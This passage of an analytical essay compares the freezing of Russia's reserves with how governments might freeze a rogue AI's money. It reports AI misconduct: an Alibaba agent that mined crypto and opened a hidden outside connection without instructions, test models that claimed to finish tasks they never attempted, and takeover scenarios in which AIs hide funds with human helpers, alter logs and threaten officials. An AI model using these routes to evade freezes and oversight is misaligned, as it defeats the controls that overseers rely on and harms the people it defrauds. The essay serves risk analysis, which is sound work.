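Freezing the reserves did not make them European property. Most were bonds at first, but nearly all of these have matured, and about 90% of the total is now cash, according to the New Lines Institute (2025). When a bond matures, Euroclear collects the cash but cannot pass it on to Moscow. It still owes the Bank of Russia that amount, much as a bank owes its depositors.

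The EU treats the cash as Euroclear's, so the EU can take profits that Euroclear earns by investing it. Euroclear earned €6.9 billion on the Russian assets in 2024, €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026), a Russian state media report based on Euroclear's figures. The European Commission has received about €8 billion since 2024. This income backs an earlier loan to Ukraine, while the principal remains untouched, according to *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan* (Zoria, 2026). Confiscation would go further by cancelling Russia's claim to the principal or transferring that claim to someone else.

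SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, explains that for almost four years all 27 EU members had to agree every six months to keep the freeze. A single government could therefore have released the money. On 12 December 2025 the EU replaced these renewals with an open-ended ban, which it could pass by a qualified majority. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025), the ban ends only when Russia stops the war, pays Ukraine sufficient reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The regulation calls the ban temporary and leaves ownership unchanged. The Commission must review it by 31 December 2026.

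Some legal scholars think the EU used the wrong legal power. Article 122 of the EU treaty, which allowed the majority vote, is meant for economic difficulties. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy. If a court agreed, the EU might have to return to renewing the freeze by unanimous vote.

### Belgium's objection

The EU made the freeze open-ended partly to win Belgium's support for lending the money to Ukraine, according to NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025). Under this plan, Euroclear would lend its Russian cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations.

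Suppose Euroclear lent €100 in this way and a peace deal then lifted the freeze without any reparations. The Bank of Russia could demand its €100 at once, while Euroclear would still be waiting for the EU to repay it, and the EU would be waiting for Ukraine. Someone else would have to provide the money, because Euroclear could not absorb such a loss at full scale. Russian assets made up €204 billion of its bank's €244 billion balance sheet in September 2026. Belgium feared that it would have to pay, and wanted the other EU members to share the risk without a fixed limit. It also worried that Russia would sue under Belgium's old investment treaty with the Soviet Union.

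At a summit in December 2025, Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, blocked the €210 billion plan (Euractiv, *La Belgique ferme la porte à l'utilisation des actifs russes*, 2026). The EU agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion by other means.

Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain tried to revive the idea of using Russia's frozen assets in August 2026. Their letter accepted that no EU member should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, 2026). Belgium's foreign minister replied that its reasons for opposing the idea had "not magically disappeared" (Euronews, *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets*, 2026). In October, Belgian Prime Minister De Wever told parliament he was certain the European Commission would not reopen the debate (The Brussels Times, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not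 reopen debate*, 2026).

De Wever offered his resignation on 2 November over a budget dispute, according to Meduza's *One of the EU's most vocal opponents of seizing Russian assets* (2026). According to Sputnik's *Belgium Will Not Yield to EU on Russian Assets* (2026), his departure might change little because the other Belgian parties also oppose the plan. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in that conclusion, but it was relaying a report from Brussels.

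### Russia's lawsuits

The Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025 for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $229 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Central Bank Seeks $230Bln From Euroclear Over Frozen Assets* (2025). The court awarded the full sum on 15 May 2026. The sum covers the frozen cash, the blocked securities and lost profits, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Euroclear said it did not recognise the court's jurisdiction and that the assets would stay frozen.

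Like the Dhaka court that ordered RCBC to pay $81 million, the Moscow court can't collect money from a foreign institution on its own. The EU's December regulation forbids member states to enforce such judgments. Russia could seize assets that Euroclear holds in Russia for its customers, or ask courts in friendlier countries to enforce the judgment.

In July 2026 the EU also restricted attempts to get Russian judgments recognised outside the EU. The Bank of Russia challenged the new restrictions in an EU court on 15 September, calling them interference in its legal proceedings in Belgium, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). It has also asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters to look for evidence that Euroclear helped shape the new rules. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank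 takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027.

Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, has said that the push to use the frozen assets makes international investors doubt the EU's commitment to the rule of law, according to Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets* (2026). Other central banks also keep bonds at Euroclear, so they have reason to watch what happens to Russia's assets.

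### Iran in 1979 and Afghanistan in 2021

Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later Iran said it would withdraw its money from American banks, and President Carter froze its assets within hours. The freeze covered about $12 billion and lasted 14 months. Under the deal that freed the hostages in January 1981, Iran received just under $3 billion at once. About $3.7 billion went to repay bank loans, and much of the rest went into accounts to cover American claims against Iran.

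The United States blocked about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves within days of the Taliban taking Kabul on 15 August 2021. It later moved half to a fund in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people. The fund had paid out nothing by early 2025. Relatives of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks claimed the other half, but a judge ruled against them in 2023.

The United States could act quickly and alone in both cases because much of the money was in American banks. Russia had moved its reserves to avoid this, so the United States needed allies to freeze them. None of the three owners got all its money back, although Iran got some by giving up something the United States wanted. A rogue AI might also have something to trade, such as stolen data.

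### Could governments do the same to a rogue AI?

Well-known plans for dealing with a loss of control over an AI mostly concern its computers. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, compared options that included shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialised software to fight the AI. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power check their customers' identities, an idea borrowed from banking. Neither the comparison nor the proposal sets out who would freeze a rogue AI's money or under which law.

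The Russian freeze depended on a known owner, a small number of large custodians and governments that controlled the currencies. Russia also couldn't move the assets over the weekend, which helped. A rogue AI with one large account at a Western bank would be an easier target than Russia, since a single court order might be enough. Thousands of small accounts under human names would be much harder to freeze.

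Governments could probably find a legal basis for freezing a rogue AI's money. American emergency sanctions cover property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and an AI system is neither. But the EU's ban on transactions with Russia's central bank also covers anyone acting on the bank's behalf or at its direction, and lawmakers could copy that wording for people who hold money for an AI. Prosecutors can bring a forfeiture case against the money itself, as they did with the Prince Group bitcoin. Stablecoin issuers can also block an address without knowing who owns it.

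Finding the accounts would be harder. Havrylchyk explains that banks often hold many customers' securities in one pooled account, so the depository does not know the final owners. Even the search for the Bank of Russia's assets took years. In December 2025, almost four years after the freeze, the EU ordered institutions to report which of the bank's assets they held. The New Lines Institute estimates that $105 billion to $126 billion of the frozen cash is outside the EU. Russia had at least published the currencies it held, which a rogue AI would not do. It stopped giving such details in March 2022 to reduce the risk from sanctions, according to the Bank of Russia's *Disclosure of Russia's international reserves* (2022).

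Governments that can't identify a rogue AI's accounts could freeze every suspicious one. Suppose the AI has $30 million in 3,000 accounts of $10,000 each, hidden among 100 million accounts. If the banks' software spots 90% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, the banks would freeze 2,700 of the AI's accounts and about 100,000 others. About 97% of the frozen accounts would belong to innocent people, and the AI would still have $3 million in the accounts the software missed.

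Broad freezes have already hurt people who had done nothing wrong. In June 2022 the EU froze the assets of the National Settlement Depository, through which ordinary Russians held foreign shares. Russia's central bank later said that more than five million private investors had lost access to securities. Foreign investors were affected too. Clearstream's *Market Coverage* (2023) lists domestic Russian securities held through the depository as ineligible for settlement, partly because of Russia's own restrictions. In Afghanistan, a freeze coincided with a halt in foreign aid, and banks ran so short of cash that customers could withdraw only about $200 a week.

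Banks could release each account once its holder proved their identity, but people working for the AI could prove theirs too. Governments could let holders withdraw $1,000 a week from each frozen account for food and rent. The AI could then withdraw $2.7 million a week from its 2,700 frozen accounts and empty them in ten weeks.

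## What a rogue AI could keep

A rogue AI with money in thousands of small accounts could keep some of it despite a broad freeze. How much that would matter depends on what the AI needed the money for. Published takeover scenarios differ on this, and some hardly involve theft.

### What takeover scenarios assume about money

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a scenario in which AI systems with roughly human abilities arrive around 2036. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money, for instance by trading in financial markets, and spend it on more computers. His argument about money doesn't depend on the date or the number of copies, which are now mainly of historical interest.

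In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems would need somewhere to run where nobody would switch them off. He suggested that they could use promises, lies or threats to get people to rent servers and buy property for them. Humans would own everything on paper, so the authorities might find the arrangement hard to detect. If the AI systems had also earned the money, no robbed company would be asking for it back.

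In its early paper *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, listed the abilities an AI system needs to replicate on its own. They included making money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", and using it to get more computing power.

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a fictional AI called Sable that copies itself out of the company that made it. Sable then gets the use of 2,000 GPUs through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and computing capacity diverted from existing server farms. Later it also earns money as a remote freelancer. Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations, not predictions.

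Two thousand GPUs are cheap to rent compared with what the largest thefts bring in. At $3.39 an hour each, the median price for an H100 in September 2026, they would cost about $163,000 a day, or $59 million a year. An AI that stole $100 million and lost 90% of it to freezes could still rent them for two months. The Binance thief's bitcoin, worth $1.1 billion at the start of December, would cover almost 19 years at its full market value, or about six years if brokers paid only a third of that.

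Earning the same amount would be harder. North Korea's remote workers make about $10,000 a month on average, enough to rent four H100s. An AI would need nearly 500 such jobs to rent 2,000 H100s.

### What AI models managed in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills these scenarios require. AISI's *RepliBench* breaks self-replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computers. AISI ran the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks in a sealed environment, simulating outside services such as payment companies where it could.

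AISI tested seven leading models in spring 2025. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine groups. Ten attempts is probably more than an AI would get at anything involving a bank, which might lock an account after the first suspicious failure.

The models did well at making cryptocurrency transactions and navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they all failed a simple identity check that required a convincing photo and matching documents. AISI concluded that models would face "significant barriers accessing traditional financial systems without human enablers". It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because better image generators had come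 out since the test.

So in 2025 an AI system could already use money that can be held without an identity document, but would have struggled to open a bank account. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others said they had finished a task without attempting it.

On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 60% covers several skills combined, so models could still be failing identity checks. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and staying in place. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without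 anyone noticing.

Those results are more than a year old, and the later steps have since become easier. According to corsummit.netlify.app, Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that models had broken into remote computers and set up working copies of themselves there.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, could complete some programming tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgment or predicting what an opponent would do. A thief needs those skills after the theft, when banks and tracing firms start looking for the money. AI agents might therefore become able to steal a large sum before they can hide it.

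### The mining incident at Alibaba

In December 2025, a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a technical paper about an AI agent called ROME. The paper describes a real incident in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside hacker, but the alerts kept returning across several runs. They compared the firewall's records with their own and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining and opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. Neither action was part of the agent's instructions.

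Commenters on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quote a later statement attributed to Alibaba that gives a milder account. According to the statement, a model was assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server and "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" so it would have a suspicious process to study. The statement also says this happened in a sealed environment and affected nothing outside it.

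The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the paper reports a connection to an outside address and GPU time lost to mining. They may describe different episodes. It is also unclear which model was responsible. One commenter pointed out that the paper discusses the incident in its section on preparing training data, so the miner may have been another model producing training examples for ROME.

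The incident is reasonable evidence that an agent can start mining without instructions, but weak evidence that the agent was trying to build up funds. None of these accounts mentions any coins that the agent received or could have spent. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

Unlike stolen coins, mined coins have no earlier owner who could ask for them back, because the blockchain issues them new to the miner. Tracing firms also have no theft of coins to follow. As in Charles Parks's case, Alibaba lost computing that it could not recover. But Alibaba controlled the machines, so it could end the mining at any time.

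### AI agents with wallets

Many developers now give AI agents cryptocurrency on purpose. In February 2026 Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, White replied with a mock instruction telling such agents to send her all their assets. An agent that obeys instructions it finds online could lose its money to a human thief this way, and if it paid in bitcoin, it would have no more chance of reversing the payment than Binance had.

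Some of these wallets hold very little. Blockworks describes an AI that pays for its own computing from a balance of 42.17 USDC, enough to rent one H100 for about 12 hours. When the money runs out, the AI has to earn more or stop running.

The best-known wealthy AI is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency by September 2025, from donations made after it asked for funds to hire a server. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) gives an earlier figure of over $1 million and says the money came from promoting a joke token called GOAT. Both figures may overstate what the model could buy, because selling a large holding of a joke token tends to push its price down, and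 it is unclear whether the model could sell anything without its human creator.

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes AI agents dangerous in ways that bank accounts don't. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the program or reverse its payments, and its address doesn't reveal who is behind it. Even if someone shut the agent down, the scheme could keep taking money from new victims. A smart contract can also pay a supplier automatically once it receives confirmation of delivery, so suppliers who would never trust an anonymous AI might still do business with one.

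The paper's claim that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" fits bitcoin best. It is too broad, since Circle, Tether, Sui's validators and Arbitrum's council have all frozen some accounts. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens and that governments can put pressure on exchanges.

Marino and Juels want developers to consider spending limits, payments that need a second signature, and human approval for unusual transactions. They note that many of these safeguards must be in place before the agent gets access to the money. A company could build such safeguards into a wallet it gives an agent, but they wouldn't restrict a wallet that a rogue AI made for itself.

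### How long each holding would last

The table orders six kinds of holding from shortest-lived to longest-lived. The times are rough guesses based on human cases, assuming banks, courts and companies are working normally.

| Holding | How long an AI might keep it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked bank balance | Hours to days | The victim complains and a bank blocks the account |
| Stolen stablecoins | Under an hour to many months | The issuer blocks the address |
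| Stolen money in accounts under real people's names | Weeks to a few years | A bank asks questions, or a helper confesses or takes the money |
| Honestly earned income | Until somebody discovers the AI | A bank, employer or host closes the account |
| Native coins | Years | Someone finds the private key or wipes every copy |
| Goods and services already used | Permanently | Nothing |

Stolen money in a bank account is the easiest to lose because the bank can freeze it without knowing that an AI is involved or where it is running. The victim only has to notice and complain in time. The FBI's team got 58% of the money frozen in the cases it took on in 2025, and an AI that left the money where it first arrived would probably keep a smaller share of it than the average thief.

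Stablecoins have the same weakness, but the issuer has to learn of the theft and decide to act. Issuers began acting within an hour of the Binance theft, but small thefts get less attention, so an AI might keep $50,000 much longer than $1 billion.

An account in a real person's name attracts less suspicion, because the bank has checked a real customer with genuine documents and the AI instructs that customer privately. But the AI then depends on a helper who may lose their nerve or keep the money, and it can't sue to get the money back.

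Suppose ten helpers hold $1 million each, and each has a 20% chance per year of confessing, being caught or running off with the money. If the helpers know nothing about one another and police can't link them, the AI can expect to have about half the money left after three years, because 0.8³ is about 0.51. If any one failure would lead police to all the others, the AI's chance of still having the money after three years is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. More helpers therefore protect the money only if police can't get from one to another, and tracing firms look for links such as a common source of stolen money.

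Honestly earned money has no victim trying to recover it. A client who is happy with the AI's software has no reason to dispute the payment, and there are no stolen coins for an exchange to recognise. The AI would probably still need a human helper or a false identity to be paid through a bank, so discovery could cut off its pay immediately. Prosecutors could also seek forfeiture of income that the AI had earned by pretending to be a person. But an AI that spent its monthly wages as they arrived would have little money to lose at any one time.

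Native coins such as bitcoin rank above earned income because finding them isn't enough to seize them. A bank that learned it was serving a rogue AI could lock the account the same day, but police who found the AI's bitcoin would still need the private key. James Zhong kept his stolen bitcoin for nine years. Stolen bitcoin is less useful than wages, though, because brokers demand a discount and its price swings. If an AI earned bitcoin legitimately, there would be no victim to complain and no issuer to freeze the coins.

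Nobody can take back computing that an AI has already used. The AI may have used it to make something lasting, such as a better version of itself, or just to run a failed experiment. Police who found the computers could delete whatever was stored on them, but any copies elsewhere would survive.

### Why theft might gain an AI little

Holdings near the bottom of the table are secure partly because they are hard to exchange for anything else. Bitcoin can sit at an address for years, but to keep running, the AI has to pay a company that rents out computers, or a broker who will convert the coins into something that company accepts, and people at either business could refuse.

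Human thieves have had years to find brokers. North Korea sells its coins through Chinese launderers who have dealt with it before and know it will have more to sell next year. A broker approached by an unknown AI would have good reason to take the coins and send nothing back. A smart contract could protect the AI if it were swapping one token for another, since both sides of the trade take place on the blockchain. But the contract can't check whether cash has changed hands without relying on someone's report.

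North Korea also has territory where American authorities can't seize apartments or arrest hackers. A rogue AI would have no such refuge unless a government offered it one. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might make a deal with a government, particularly if they already controlled military equipment, but such a deal would take far more than money.

A rogue AI would also depend on its suppliers more than a human thief does, because a cloud company could stop a copy of the AI by closing the account it runs on. The AI could pay several companies to run copies, but it would have to satisfy all of them. Nobody could spend $1 billion on computing within a few days, so most of the money from a large theft would stay exposed for months while victims, police and tracing firms looked for it.

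Stealing a large sum also draws attention that a careful AI would prefer to avoid. The Binance theft brought in the FBI, several tracing firms and courts on two continents within weeks. An AI that needed $5 million a month could steal that much with less publicity, but it would have to repeat the theft every month, and each theft would give investigators more clues.

### Why keeping the money may not matter

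These arguments are strongest against an AI that plans to get rich and stay rich. Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, worry about an AI that needs much less. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

Paying two people $10,000 a month for six months costs $120,000. An AI could steal that much and lose it the following year without affecting its plans. The Binance thief's bitcoin alone, which no company could freeze, would cover this budget more than 9,000 times. Freezes offer little protection against a threat this cheap, so laboratories would have to catch it through their own checks on staff and materials.

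Whether two assistants would be enough depends on biology and on how capable the AI is, so thefts of money can't settle it. The thefts do show that a short period of control over money is realistic.

An AI could also get money without stealing it. Truth Terminal asked for money and people sent it. Axios mentions an agent, built by the engineer Dan Botero, that decided without prompting to look for a job. Neither case shows an AI earning a steady income against its developers' wishes, and there is little public evidence that any AI has done so. But models that can do weeks of programming work could sell that work. The skill AIs were most likely to lack in 2025 was passing identity checks, and AISI expected them to get better at it.

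Earning money looks like a more serious risk than stealing it, because banks and issuers usually act once a theft is discovered, and money earned through honest work involves no theft.

### If the AI interferes with the institutions

The times in the table would also be longer if an AI could disable or deceive the people who order freezes. Human thieves have done this on a small scale, as when the Bangladesh Bank hackers stopped the printouts. Takeover scenarios go further. Karnofsky imagines AI systems threatening political leaders and chief executives, or using a company's servers for their own ends while making the servers appear to do their normal work. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, according to SuperSummary, Sable covers its tracks by altering logs at the company that made it. A bank that relied on altered records might not notice a theft, and an issuer whose managers gave in to threats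 might not freeze stolen tokens.

An AI would have to do this to many institutions to protect several kinds of holding. If it controlled one stablecoin issuer, other issuers could still freeze their own tokens, and banks and exchanges could still lock accounts. This safeguard would be weaker if the institutions all used the same AI model. In the book, companies run copies of Sable that secretly work together. If banks and issuers relied on such a model to spot suspicious payments, their separate checks could all fail at once. People would then need records that the AI could not alter and a way to send orders to a bank or issuer without going through the AI.
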